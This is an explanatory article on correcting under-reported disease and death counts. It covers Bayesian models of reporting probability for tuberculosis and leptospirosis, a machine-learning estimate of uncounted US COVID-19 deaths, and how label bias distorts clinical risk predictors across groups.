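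Low reporting makes the equations for π and λ even harder to tell apart. When π is small, the logistic curve is nearly exponential, so it has almost the same shape as the equation for λ. Ecologists have the same problem with animal sightings, which depend on where animals live and where people look. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) lists uniformly low detection and shared or strongly correlated covariates as conditions in which estimates become unreliable.

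Stoner and colleagues tested the effect of putting covariates in the wrong part of the model by simulating data with one risk covariate and one reporting covariate, then swapping them. The corrected counts were worse than those from a model with no covariates. The researchers suggest leaving out any covariate whose place is in serious doubt. This is sensible advice for a minor covariate, but if poverty is left out, the differences between rich and poor counties remain in the records, and the model will still assign them to risk or to reporting through its other terms.

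Some researchers have modelled poverty as affecting reporting, and others as affecting risk. Bradshaw and Blei analysed assault reports from 1,973 US colleges and universities from 2014 to 2019, and used the share of students with Pell grants, federal aid for students in financial need, as a reporting covariate only. Earlier research on who reports assaults gave some support for this choice. They estimated that the odds of an assault being reported were about 45% lower at a college with 20 percentage points more Pell recipients. Stoner and colleagues used unemployment and other measures of deprivation as risk covariates only, and found that higher unemployment was associated with more tuberculosis. Because each team let poverty affect only one side of its model, neither result is evidence that poverty has no effect on the other side.

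### Breaking the tie with outside information

One remedy is to find some areas with complete records and fix π at 1 there, so that their counts estimate λ directly. If the risk covariates have the same relation to λ elsewhere, the model can predict λ for the other areas and attribute the shortfall in their counts to under-reporting. In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, adding complete counts reduced the error in the corrected counts more than tightening the prior did. When the gap of interest is between rich and poor, the areas with complete records need to include poor ones, or the model has to extrapolate the effect of poverty on risk.

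Such data are scarce. *Bias Correction in Clustered Underreported Data* (de Oliveira, Argiento and colleagues, 2022) notes that three papers on these methods used the same small example. In 1987, researchers asked 203 doctors in four European countries to fill in a death certificate for one 51-year-old woman with cervical cancer, and checked how many did it correctly. The results are of little use for estimating reporting rates for other diseases, or for death certificates today.

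Late reports are easier to correct than missing ones. Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020), in *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, predicted each day's hospital deaths from the part already reported, using earlier days with full totals to estimate how much a first count usually missed. Cases that are never recorded don't appear in any later total, so their number can't be estimated this way.

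The other common remedy is an informative prior on the average reporting rate, usually from a survey or an inventory study. De Oliveira and colleagues require a prior only for the areas with the best data. They sort areas into groups from best to worst data quality and assume that the reporting rate falls or stays level from each group to the next. If γ₁ is the share of cases that the best group misses and γ₂ is the extra share that the second group misses, the reporting rate π is 1 − γ₁ in the best group and 1 − γ₁ − γ₂ in the second.

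This suits places where the only good estimates come from well-run districts. But the variable that defines the groups cannot also appear on the risk side, so any difference between the groups that the risk covariates don't explain looks like under-reporting. De Oliveira and colleagues expect poor living conditions to affect both infant deaths and their registration, and they argue that the risk and reporting sides may use correlated variables as long as the variables aren't identical. Meeting that condition is enough for a unique answer in theory, but the simulations by Brennan and colleagues give reason to doubt that it is always enough in practice.

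Brennan and colleagues also ran one of the few tests against known totals. They treated diabetes visits by hospital inpatients, about 1% of all diabetes visits, as the recorded cases and tried to recover the total. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, their model scored 749, compared with 37,400 for a model that ignored the missing visits and 450 for one fitted to the complete data. Their model did well, but they had chosen its form after looking at plots of the true rates, and they had steered π towards its true average. In a second test, on injuries from violence, the intervals for π ran from nearly 0 to nearly 1 even with such help, although the estimated totals were still more accurate than the uncorrected ones. The tests show that the method can work well with good outside information, but they give no reason to expect the same without it.

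### Tuberculosis in Brazil

Brazilian law requires health services to notify every case of tuberculosis, but some cases never reach the national database. Stoner and colleagues corrected the counts for Brazil's 557 micro-regions from 2012 to 2014. They modelled tuberculosis risk using unemployment, urbanisation, the number of people per room, the indigenous share of the population, and terms for regional differences that these didn't explain. The reporting covariate was treatment timeliness, the share of patients who started treatment within a day, which they took as a sign of how well resourced the local tuberculosis programme was.

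Stoner and colleagues needed a prior for the share of cases detected because no micro-region had complete counts. The World Health Organization had estimated from inventory studies that Brazil detected 91% of its cases in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014, each with an interval more than 20 percentage points wide. The resulting prior was centred on 88% for a region with average timeliness, with a 95% range from about 70% to 96%.

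They had already tested the effect of a wrong prior on 100 simulated areas with a true average reporting rate of 50%. They gave the model priors with different centres and widths, and checked how often its 95% intervals contained the true counts. Coverage was good unless the prior was both far from the truth and very narrow. With a moderately wrong prior, centred on 65%, the estimate moved part of the way back towards 50%. They made their prior wider than the WHO figures directly implied, because the tests suggested that with the narrower prior the intervals would start to miss the true counts too often if the centre was off by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, which here means a true rate of 82% instead of 88%.

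These tests are reassuring about the prior, but in all of them each covariate was in the correct part of the model. If the WHO's inventory studies overstated coverage, as such studies tend to, the prior is too high, which makes the corrected counts too low.

The estimated reporting probability in micro-regions where under 10% of patients started treatment within a day was about two-thirds of that in micro-regions where over 90% did. For example, if the prompt regions record 90% of their cases, the slow ones record about 60%, so a fair comparison multiplies the prompt regions' counts by 1.11 and the slow regions' counts by 1.67. Tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported nationally each year, according to the model. Incidence was more than twice as high where unemployment exceeded 15% as where it was below 5%, and urbanisation made a similar difference.

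The model fitted the recorded counts well, and its 95% intervals contained 99.6% of them. But recorded counts can only test πλ, so the good fit doesn't show that the correction is right.

Estimated tuberculosis incidence rose with crowding over most of the range but fell in the regions with the most people per room, where one would expect the disease to spread fastest. Stoner and colleagues suggest that these regions may have extra under-reporting that treatment timeliness doesn't capture. If so, the model attributed missing cases to low incidence, and the corrected map still understates tuberculosis in some of the most crowded parts of Brazil. Data there were sparse, so the drop could also be noise.

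### Treating the count as a minimum

An older approach uses a censored likelihood instead of estimating π. Analysts mark certain areas as under-reported and treat their counts as lower limits. If County H has 500 recorded cases, the model uses the probability of exactly 500 cases when the analyst trusts the count, and the probability of 500 or more when the analyst doesn't.

Someone still has to decide which areas to mark. Stoner and colleagues describe a study of leprosy in Olinda, Brazil, that marked every area above a chosen level of deprivation, and they object that the choice of level was subjective. A later version of the method estimates the probability that each area is under-reported. In both versions, the mark doesn't show how much is missing, so both treat an area that lost 5% of its cases the same as one that lost 70%. Marking areas this way avoids a prior on the reporting rate,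 but it gives a much weaker basis for comparing two groups when both lose cases but at different rates.

### Recent work in Puerto Rico and Ethiopia

Leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from the environment, often looks like any other fever, so doctors in Puerto Rico miss many cases. *A Bayesian Spatiotemporal Model to Estimate Disease Burden Using Hospital-Based Active Surveillance* (Strong, Muñoz-Zanzi and Ward, 2026) uses data from a project that recruited and tested 406 patients with unexplained fever at four emergency departments. Sixteen tested positive, and routine surveillance had found only one of them.

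Reporting rates may differ between hospitals, but the health department publishes counts only by region. Strong and colleagues therefore replaced the single π with an average over hospitals:

π for a region = Σ (chance that a patient goes to hospital h) × (chance that hospital h's case reaches the records)

They estimated the first factor from travel times. For the whole island, they got 35 cases per 100,000 people in 2023 (20 to 65), compared with 9 on record. The estimate still excludes people who don't go to a hospital.

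The average hospital's reporting probability was estimated at 22% (12% to 40%). This is well above one in 16, or 6%, probably in large part because of the priors. Under different assumptions about test accuracy, the estimated rate was about 41 or 27 per 100,000. A large undercount seems very likely under any of these assumptions, but there is almost no evidence on whether more cases go unreported in some regions than in others. The estimates for the four hospitals ranged only from 21% to 24%, with very wide intervals, so the data could barely distinguish between them.

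*Quantifying undetected tuberculosis in Ethiopia using a novel geospatial modelling approach* (Wolde, Clements and colleagues, 2025) estimates undetected cases without modelling π. It uses prevalence surveys to estimate how many people in each district had tuberculosis, then subtracts the cases recorded by the national programme. The total was 51,041 undetected cases, with an interval from 50,599 to 51,486. Random variation alone would give a count of that size an interval about that wide, so the interval seems to leave out the uncertainty in the survey estimates, many of which rest on a national survey from 2010–2011.

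Wealthier districts had fewer undetected cases. But the number of undetected cases is (1 − π)λ, which rises both when more people are ill (higher λ) and when the programme misses a larger share of them (lower π). Comparing π across districts would have shown whether the programme missed a larger share of cases in poorer districts.

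## Finding uncounted COVID-19 deaths with a trained predictor

A model of reporting needs outside information, such as a set of places with complete records. During the pandemic, American hospitals came close to having complete records of the COVID-19 deaths that occurred there, because they tested most of their patients. People who died at home often had no test.

Kiang and colleagues (2026), in *Applying machine learning to identify unrecognized COVID-19 deaths*, used this difference to correct the record. They trained a predictor only on hospital deaths, then applied it to deaths outside hospitals. This kept the death certificates most likely to be wrong out of the training set, whereas County B's predictor was trained on data in which 750 missed cases were labeled zero.

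### Learning from hospital deaths

The data were death certificates for adults aged 25 and over who died of natural causes between March 2020 and December 2021. Of these, 1,878,456 died as hospital inpatients and 3,850,161 died elsewhere. Kiang and colleagues assumed that the inpatients' recorded label s was the true outcome y. Andrew Stokes, the study's senior author, justified this by saying that testing in hospitals was "near-universal" (Boston University, *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths Reveal Critical Gaps*).

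The predictor identifies death certificates that resemble those of hospital patients who died of COVID-19. In a 2024 conference abstract, *A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Identify COVID-19 Deaths Among Excess Deaths*, Kiang and Stokes described an earlier version. It combined the certificates with county data on population, health services and death investigation, and with each county's monthly trends in excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths.

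Kiang and colleagues compared 16 candidate models and chose one with an AUC of 0.90. It flagged 79% of the COVID-19 deaths (a sensitivity of 0.79) and wrongly flagged 15% of the others (a specificity of 0.85). Comparing many models helps avoid a poor choice of method, but only hospital deaths had trusted labels, so the comparison couldn't show which model would work best on deaths at home.

### 19% more, or 16% uncounted

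The estimate was 995,787 COVID-19 deaths, compared with 840,251 on record, a difference of 155,536. CIDRAP's *Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%* divides the difference by the recorded deaths, while an Associated Press report in Newsday divides it by the estimated total and says that about 16% of deaths went uncounted. Both are right:

155,536 / 840,251 = 18.5%

155,536 / 995,787 = 15.6%

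Kiang and colleagues report their results as an adjusted reporting ratio (ARR), the estimated total divided by the recorded total. The national ARR was 1.19. Its inverse, 0.84, is an estimate of c, the share of true cases that were recorded.

| Deaths | ARR | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.19 | 84% |
| At home | 2.60 | 38% |
| In Alabama | 1.67 | 60% |
| Less than high-school education | 1.29 | 78% |
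| High-school diploma or equivalent | 1.18 | 85% |
| Some college | 1.15 | 87% |
| Hispanic | 1.31 | 76% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 1.24 | 81% |
| Black | 1.19 | 84% |
| White | 1.15 | 87% |
| Counties in the lowest fifth by income | 1.34 | 75% |
| Counties in the lowest fifth by college attendance | 1.37 | 73% |

Most of the uncounted deaths, 111,245, occurred at home. Another 17,346 occurred in hospices and 14,832 in outpatient clinics and emergency departments. Many of the death certificates gave Alzheimer's disease, cardiovascular disease or diabetes as the cause.

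About half of the uncounted deaths were among White adults, because most Americans who die are White. Hispanic adults made up about 17% of recorded COVID-19 deaths but 28% of uncounted ones. If these estimates are right, correcting the Hispanic-to-White ratio of death rates in the official record requires multiplying it by 1.31/1.15, or about 1.14. The correction for the Black-to-White ratio is only about 1.03.

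A group can have a high ARR because certifiers missed many of its deaths outside hospital, or simply because more of its members died there. Because the study takes the hospital count as correct,

ARR = h + (1 − h) × R

where h is the share of a group's recorded COVID-19 deaths that happened in hospital, and R is the ratio of estimated to recorded deaths outside hospital. Suppose R is 1.5 for two groups. If 70% of one group's recorded deaths were in hospital, its ARR is 1.15. If only 40% of the other's were, its ARR is 1.30, although certifiers did equally well for both groups outside hospital. The second group's record is still less complete, but better certification of home deaths isn't the only way to fix it. Getting more of the dying to a hospital would help too.

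The highest monthly ARR fell from 1.49 in the first wave to 1.19 in the second. Alabama, Oklahoma and South Carolina had the highest ratios, but deaths went uncounted outside the South too. New York had an estimated 23,005 uncounted deaths, nearly as many as Texas, which fits Noh and Danuser's suspicion that New York had missed many.

### From flagged certificates to a count

A classifier with an AUC of 0.90 can still give a badly wrong total. Some of the deaths it flags had another cause, and some of the deaths it passes over were COVID-19. These mistakes rarely cancel:

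predicted share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

At the hospital sensitivity of 0.79 and specificity of 0.85, if COVID-19 caused 10% of deaths in a group, the model flags 7.9% of all deaths correctly and 13.5% wrongly, or 21.4% in total. If COVID-19 caused 20%, the model flags 27.8%. So one group can have twice another's true share of COVID-19 deaths but a flagged share only 30% higher. The model's count is too high when COVID-19 caused less than about 42% of deaths and too low when it caused more.

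With a specificity of 0.85, the model would flag about 577,500 of the 3.85 million deaths outside hospitals even if COVID-19 caused none of them. That is 58% of the published national total, and hospitals recorded most of the country's COVID-19 deaths. The total therefore can't be a raw count of flags unless false alarms were much rarer outside hospitals than inside.

A researcher can avoid this bias in several ways. One is to raise the score needed for a flag until the two kinds of mistake balance, though they balance for only one true share. Another is to add up predicted probabilities instead of counting flags, so that ten deaths, each with a 10% chance, together count as one. This gives the right total if the probabilities are calibrated. A third is to solve the equation above for the true share, which gives the formula used to correct antibody surveys for test errors.

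That correction is very sensitive to the specificity. Suppose COVID-19 caused 10% of the deaths outside hospital, and a researcher corrects the count with a specificity of 0.85 when the true value is 0.84. The corrected total would be about 54,000 deaths too high, which is a third of the uncounted deaths that Kiang and colleagues estimated.

An error that affects only one group can make two groups appear to differ when they don't. If COVID-19 caused 10% of deaths in both groups, but the real specificity is 0.80 in the first and 0.85 in the second, the same correction gives 17% for the first group and 10% for the second.

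Each of these remedies uses something measured in hospital (a threshold, calibrated probabilities or a pair of error rates), so whether it works depends on how accurate the hospital labels are and how closely home deaths resemble hospital deaths.

### How good were the hospital labels?

*Assessment of Hospital-Onset SARS-CoV-2 Infection Rates* (Hatfield, Baggs and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that testing was near-universal. Of 4.4 million stays at 288 hospitals between July 2020 and June 2022, only 37.2% had an admission test on record. The share was below 25% in nearly three in ten of the monthly hospital records studied.

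The 37% figure is less damaging than it looks, because the study covered all patients, including people admitted for planned operations or childbirth, and a patient dying of pneumonia was presumably much more likely to be tested. The laboratory records also seem incomplete. In 187,488 stays, the patient had a COVID-19 diagnosis but no positive test on file, more than the 171,564 stays with a positive test. Some of these patients may have tested positive before they arrived. So 37% probably understates testing even among ordinary patients, though "near-universal" may overstate it at some hospitals.

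Testing also doesn't determine which cause of death the doctor records. *Excess natural-cause deaths in California by cause and setting* reports that hospital deaths from diabetes rose shortly before recorded COVID-19 deaths did, and interprets this as a sign that doctors had certified some COVID-19 deaths as diabetes. There were probably few such deaths, since diabetes deaths in California's hospitals were only about 50 above expectation over the year. Missed COVID-19 deaths in the training data would make the predictor flag too few similar deaths at home, which would make the national estimate too low.

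Critics more often worry about overcounting, in which doctors attribute a death to COVID-19 when the person merely had the virus. Dinerstein raises this objection in *Bring Out Your Dead*, a commentary for the American Council on Science and Health, and adds that hospitals often leave death certificates to junior doctors who barely knew the patient. The coding rules don't help prevent this error because they treat a positive test alone the same as a full illness, according to *COVID-19 as cause of death*, a study of how coders classify certificates.

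*Death Certificate–Based ICD-10 Diagnosis Codes for COVID-19 Mortality Surveillance* (Gundlapalli, Lavery and colleagues, 2021) checked for this kind of error. Of 378,048 US certificates from 2020 that named COVID-19, 92% also listed either a plausible consequence, such as pneumonia or respiratory failure, or a plausible contributing condition. This makes large-scale fabrication of COVID-19 deaths unlikely. It is weaker evidence against miscounting people who died with the virus but not from it, because many of them would also have had a contributing condition.

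### Do deaths at home resemble deaths in hospital?

The method also requires that a home death and a hospital death with the same features be equally likely to be due to COVID-19. This is a version of the same-risk assumption, known technically as covariate shift, under which the mix of features may differ between two settings but the risk for any given set of features is the same. Dinerstein notes that Kiang and colleagues name the move from hospital deaths to home deaths as the largest potential source of bias in their approach.

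Their main support for it was earlier work on timing. In the California data, excess deaths outside hospital that nobody had attributed to COVID-19 rose and fell with reported COVID-19 deaths. The correlation was strongest, at 0.73, between reported COVID-19 deaths and these other deaths a week earlier. This is good evidence that certifiers missed many COVID-19 deaths at home, but it doesn't show that those deaths left the same traces on a certificate as hospital deaths did.

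One reason to expect a difference is that COVID-19 affected who went to hospital. Suppose that, of 1,000 people whose death certificates and circumstances look identical to the model, 300 died of COVID-19 and 700 of something else. Suppose also that 80% of the COVID-19 patients reached a hospital before they died, but only 40% of the others did.

| | COVID-19 | Other causes | COVID-19 share |
|---|---|---|---|
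| Died in hospital | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| Died elsewhere | 60 | 420 | 12.5% |

A model trained perfectly on the hospital deaths would give each of these people a 46% chance of having died of COVID-19. For the 480 who died elsewhere, it would estimate about 222 COVID-19 deaths instead of the actual 60, and more hospital data would not correct the error.

Judging by the California figures, COVID-19 seems to have shifted where people died. Leaving aside nursing homes and hospices, about 38% of natural deaths would normally have been in hospital, based on earlier trends. Even if every excess death outside hospital had been an unrecognised case, 57% of COVID-19 deaths would have been in hospital. The bias is smaller than in the example to the extent that the features separate COVID-19 from other causes. Certificates that list respiratory failure or pneumonia must help with this, but a certificate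 for someone found dead at home may list only heart disease.

The bias could also run the other way. If the model relies on details that only hospital doctors observe, it will miss home deaths whose certificates lack those details.

Diabetes is one example of why deaths in and out of hospital are hard to compare. It makes COVID-19 more dangerous, so it may help identify COVID-19 deaths in hospitals. In California, diabetes deaths outside hospitals were 37% above expectation in the first pandemic year, while those in hospitals were 2% above. Many of the people who died at home may have had undiagnosed COVID-19. But Americans also filled fewer insulin prescriptions in 2020, and the death certificate of someone who died for lack of insulin could look very similar. California also had 3,652 fewer cancer deaths than expected in hospitals and 5,536 more outside them, partly because people avoided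 hospitals.

Kiang and colleagues checked whether the model treated demographic groups fairly, but only on inpatient deaths, because the true cause of the other deaths is unknown. A model can be equally accurate for Hispanic and White patients who die in hospital and still be less accurate for one of these groups when the deaths occur at home. For example, if uninsured people with diabetes more often died at home without treatment, the model might wrongly attribute more deaths to COVID-19 in the group with less insurance. The estimated Hispanic ratio of 1.31 would then partly reflect the model's errors, and passing the inpatient check would not rule this out.

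### How far the estimate could move

The 95% uncertainty interval for the total is 990,313 to 1,001,363, or an ARR between 1.18 and 1.19. When Kiang and colleagues changed the assumptions of their analysis, they got ratios as high as 1.44. Applied to the whole country, 1.44 would mean about 370,000 uncounted deaths instead of 156,000. The published interval is evidently far too narrow to use as a range for the true number of deaths.

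Some states, including Vermont, had ratios below 1. This could not happen if the method only added missed deaths to the official count, so the model must also have classified some deaths that certifiers attributed to COVID-19 as deaths from other causes. The 155,536 is therefore a net figure, and the model's classification differed from the certifier's on more certificates than that.

Vermont's death certifiers may have been better than the model at identifying COVID-19 deaths. Vermont Public's *Nearly 3,000 more deaths recorded in Vermont during peak pandemic years* describes how the state investigated deaths with COVID-like symptoms and sent out post-mortem tests. If those tests found COVID-19 deaths that didn't resemble those in hospitals, the model probably missed similar deaths in states that ran no such tests, which would make those states' ratios too low.

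A mismatch in definitions could also lower the ratio. According to Scientific American's *COVID probably killed 150,000 more people in its first two years*, the model was trained to recognise deaths with COVID-19 as an underlying cause, whereas the official count includes every death whose certificate mentions it. The effect would be small if other states resembled California, where over 95% of certificates that mentioned COVID-19 gave it as the primary cause.

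### Comparison with other evidence

The national estimate agrees well with estimates based on excess mortality. Both approaches put COVID-19 deaths about 15–20% above the official count, according to *Counting What We Lose*, a University of Minnesota profile of co-author Elizabeth Wrigley-Field. Daniel Weinberger, a Yale epidemiologist who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that the ratio was similar to excess-death estimates but that the new method was more sophisticated and gave more detail.

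The results for poor counties match too. Using county regressions, Stokes and colleagues estimated that 24% of excess deaths in the lowest-income counties and 22% in the least educated were not assigned to COVID-19. The predictor's ratios imply that 25% and 27% of COVID-19 deaths, respectively, went uncounted in similar but not identical sets of counties. The regional results differ. The regressions showed the largest gap in the West, while the predictor's three highest ratios were in two Southern regions and the Middle Atlantic.

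The model's inputs partly determine how much this agreement proves. The 2024 version used county trends in excess deaths, and if the final version did too, its estimates would tend to agree with excess mortality whether or not it had identified the right people. Kiang and colleagues also point out that their unrecognised deaths peaked in the same months as official COVID-19 deaths, but a model given the amount of COVID-19 each county reported each month would flag more deaths in those months anyway.

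The predictor's estimate of 995,787 COVID-19 deaths is also slightly awkward because it is so close to CDC's estimate of just under a million excess deaths for the period. Kiang and Stokes had earlier called excess deaths an upper bound on COVID-19 deaths, so this estimate leaves almost no room for deaths from disrupted care or other indirect effects. Wrigley-Field takes this as strong evidence that the virus, rather than the response to it, did the harm. That may be so, but the totals would also match if disrupted care killed many people while masks and distancing prevented as many deaths from influenza, or if the predictor counted some deaths from disrupted care as COVID-19 deaths.

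Separate medical records could help tell these explanations apart. *The Role of COVID-19 in Excess Mortality in Slovakia* used health-care billing records and found 18,017 people who had contact with a COVID-19 infection before they died but whose official cause of death was something else. Such records show infection, not cause of death, so relying on them can also overcount COVID-19 deaths, but it doesn't require assuming that home deaths resemble hospital deaths.

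Fihel, Janicka and colleagues (2024), in *Unrecognised COVID-19 deaths in central Europe*, also used death certificates, but included deaths outside hospitals. They measured which other conditions were listed with COVID-19 on 187,300 certificates that mentioned it. This method can only find associations among deaths that a certifier had already recognised as involving COVID-19.

Boston University suggests that similar methods could help count drug overdoses, deaths in police custody and deaths from extreme heat. Overdoses are the most promising, provided some districts run toxicology tests on nearly everyone who might have died of one. It is harder to think of a suitable training set for deaths in custody. Feldman and colleagues found that death certificates missed 38% of police killings even in the richest fifth of counties, so training data from those counties would still label many police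 killings as zeros.

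## What a predictor learns when one group's cases are recorded less often

Kiang and colleagues could train on hospital deaths because they trusted the labels there. Most model builders have no subset with labels they trust, so they train on every row, including missed cases labeled as zeros. This produces systematic errors. Under fairly simple assumptions, the predictor learns each person's true risk multiplied by their group's ascertainment probability.

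### True risk times c

Take everyone in group g who has the same features x, and suppose that a share q of them have s = 1. The predictor must give them all the same score, f. The usual training penalty, log loss, averages

−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

over these people, and it is smallest when f = q. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, the score settles at p(s = 1 | x, g), the share of such people who have a case on record.

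If no healthy person has a case on record, then s = 1 requires both that the person was ill and that the case reached the record. Suppose also that every true case in a group has the same chance c_g of reaching it, whatever the person's other features. Then

p(s = 1 | x, g) = p(y = 1 | x, g) × c_g

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive this as a special case of a more general formula. If a share e of healthy people are also wrongly recorded as cases, the learned risk becomes (c_g − e) × true risk + e.

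Suppose two people, one from group A and one from group B, both have a true risk of 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Learned risk | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Selected at a cut-off of 0.3? | Yes | No |
| True risk needed to reach the cut-off | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The last row is the cut-off divided by c. A clinic that offers treatment to everyone who scores above 0.3 in effect holds group B to a standard twice as strict. More data would bring the scores closer to 0.48 and 0.24, not to 0.6.

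With a cut-off of 0.5, the clinic would treat no one in group B, because even a person who is certain to be ill scores only 0.4. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes the same failure, in which the most accurate rule on the recorded data labels a whole group negative once enough of its positives are recorded as negatives.

Within each group, the scores rank patients in the same order as their true risks, because every true risk in the group is multiplied by the same number. If the clinic served only group B and had room for 50 patients, it would pick the same 50 using the scores as it would using the true risks. But the scores can put patients from different groups in the wrong order. Someone in A with a true risk of 0.4 scores 0.32, ahead of someone in B with a true risk of 0.7, who scores 0.28.

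Even the ranking within a group can be wrong if c, the share of cases that are recorded, varies inside the group. Suppose the people in B who live alone have a true risk of 0.6 but see doctors so rarely that only 30% of their cases are recorded, while the others have a true risk of 0.3 and 80% of their cases are recorded. The people living alone then score 0.18 and the others 0.24, which reverses the true order. If c rises with risk instead, the ranking stays correct.

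The predictor is also miscalibrated, but the usual check won't reveal it. Of the people in B who score 0.24, 60% were ill but only 24% have a case on record, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated on held-out data.

Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, measured this error as the ratio of observed to expected cases, so a value above 1 means the predictions are too low. They simulated 50,000 patients, a fifth of them in a group that doctors tested half as often in the early stage of a disease. For that group, the ratio was 1.34 with an uncorrected model and 1.02 with a model corrected using disease stage at diagnosis. Their target was the number of diagnoses the group would have had at the other group's testing rate, not the number of people who were ill. The ratio therefore corresponds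 to one c divided by the other, which would be 2 in the example above.

They then predicted chronic kidney disease from UK health records. The odds of having a urine test for it within six months were about ten times as high for patients with diabetes as for those without. For patients without diabetes, the uncorrected model had a ratio of 1.55 and the corrected one 1.01. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because nobody knows how many of these patients had undetected kidney disease, and the "observed" figure came from the correction method.

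### Deleting the group variable

One obvious remedy is to remove g from the inputs. The score then settles at an average over the groups:

p(s = 1 | x) = Σ_g p(g | x) × p(y = 1 | x, g) × c_g

Under the same-risk assumption, p(y = 1 | x, g) is the same for every group, so it comes out of the sum:

p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) × Σ_g p(g | x) × c_g

The learned risk is now the true risk multiplied by the average c among people with those features. (If the same-risk assumption fails, the average is over the people with those features who are ill.)

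Suppose the features include the neighbourhood, and that group A makes up 90% of one neighbourhood and 10% of another, with group B making up the rest. The average c is 0.76 in the first neighbourhood and 0.44 in the second, so a person with a true risk of 0.6 scores 0.456 in the first and 0.264 in the second. With a cut-off of 0.3, the clinic still misses most of the people in B who need treatment, and it now also misses those in A who live in the second neighbourhood. If the features carried no information about group membership and the groups were the same size, everyone with a true risk of 0.6 would score 0.36, which is too low by the same amount for both groups.

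So the effect of deleting g depends on how well the other features reveal it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained models to guess patients' groups from medical images. Chest X-rays revealed age, race and sex with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99, while retinal photographs revealed sex with an AUC of only 0.64. They then relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative in the training data for disease predictors, and tested the predictors on the original labels. They found no significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for guessing the group was below 0.9. Above that, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more when the group was easier to identify.

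Chest X-rays differ from retina photographs in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested it more directly by removing the features that best revealed the group, one at a time, from the same dataset. The harm from wrong labels shrank as they did so. They also compared datasets, changing different shares of the disadvantaged group's positives to negatives. The last three columns below show how much larger a share of the true positives the model found in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group.

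| Dataset and disadvantaged group | AUC for guessing the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Reoffending, African Americans | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, non-White people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

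The gaps in the last two rows are small because the wrong labels made the model find fewer true positives in both groups, including the group whose labels were correct. The formula predicts this when both groups share an average c. The original labels may also contain errors, so these experiments measure only the effect of the errors that the researchers added.

Removing features that reveal the group can therefore help, but it's hard to know which ones to remove. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proposes leaving out a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is correlated with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Living in a poor neighbourhood could be such a feature if residents are ill more often than similar people elsewhere but have fewer recorded cases. Applying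 this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the record doesn't supply.

A builder who removes group information will probably also see worse test results. Group membership helps to predict s because it helps to predict whose cases are recorded. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data have the same biases as the training data, removing group information that the model would otherwise use must reduce its predictive information. A team that trusts its held-out labels would conclude that the remedy had failed.

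The opposite approach is to keep g in training, then set it to the better-recorded group for everyone when making predictions. Under the same-risk assumption, every score is then 0.8 times the true risk, so the ranking across groups is restored. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports on a similar method for models that outline objects in images. The method reduced the gap between groups in how well the outlines matched from 21.0% to 8.9%, while fairness constraints and standard methods for noisy labels failed to close it. But if the groups differ in true risk for the same features, setting g to one value for everyone removes that real difference from the scores.

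### When doctors decide whom to test

A fixed c for each group is a poor description of a hospital, where doctors test the patients who look ill to them. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when builders label every untested patient healthy. If t is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest, and the tests are accurate, the recorded label is s = y × t. (*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes a correction for labels of this kind.)

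Chang and colleagues distinguish disparate censorship, a gap in testing rates between groups, from undertesting, in which one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. Either can occur without the other. If young patients get fewer heart tests than old ones because fewer of them have heart disease, there is a gap but perhaps no undertesting. If doctors test both age groups equally often, there is no gap, but they are probably undertesting the old.

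They analysed three settings to see when such labels make a predictor work worse for one group. They compared AUC within each group. They also compared the chance that a positive patient from group A outranks a negative patient from group B with the chance that a positive patient from B outranks a negative patient from A.

If both groups have the same mix of features and the same risk for given features, the predictor performs equally on both, even if doctors undertest one group. It can't distinguish the groups, so it makes the same errors in both, though those errors may be large.

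The same-risk assumption can hold, so that people with the same features have the same risk in either group, while one group has, for example, higher blood pressure and so a higher average risk. Chang and colleagues prove that the gap then disappears if patients in the lower-risk group have to look at least as sick as those in the higher-risk group before doctors test them. The chance of a test then rises with risk across the whole population, which preserves the ranking. If the higher-risk group has to look sicker to get a test, a gap can open.

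**The same features can indicate different risks in different groups.** For instance, women's heart attacks may come with different symptoms from men's. A predictor that is given each patient's sex can still rank everyone correctly if doctors test the women most at risk first. But if doctors look for men's symptoms in women, they will miss ill women who don't have them, and the predictor will learn to classify such women as healthy.

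The proofs for the last two settings assume that the features determine with certainty who is ill. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how closely real hospitals fit their assumptions.

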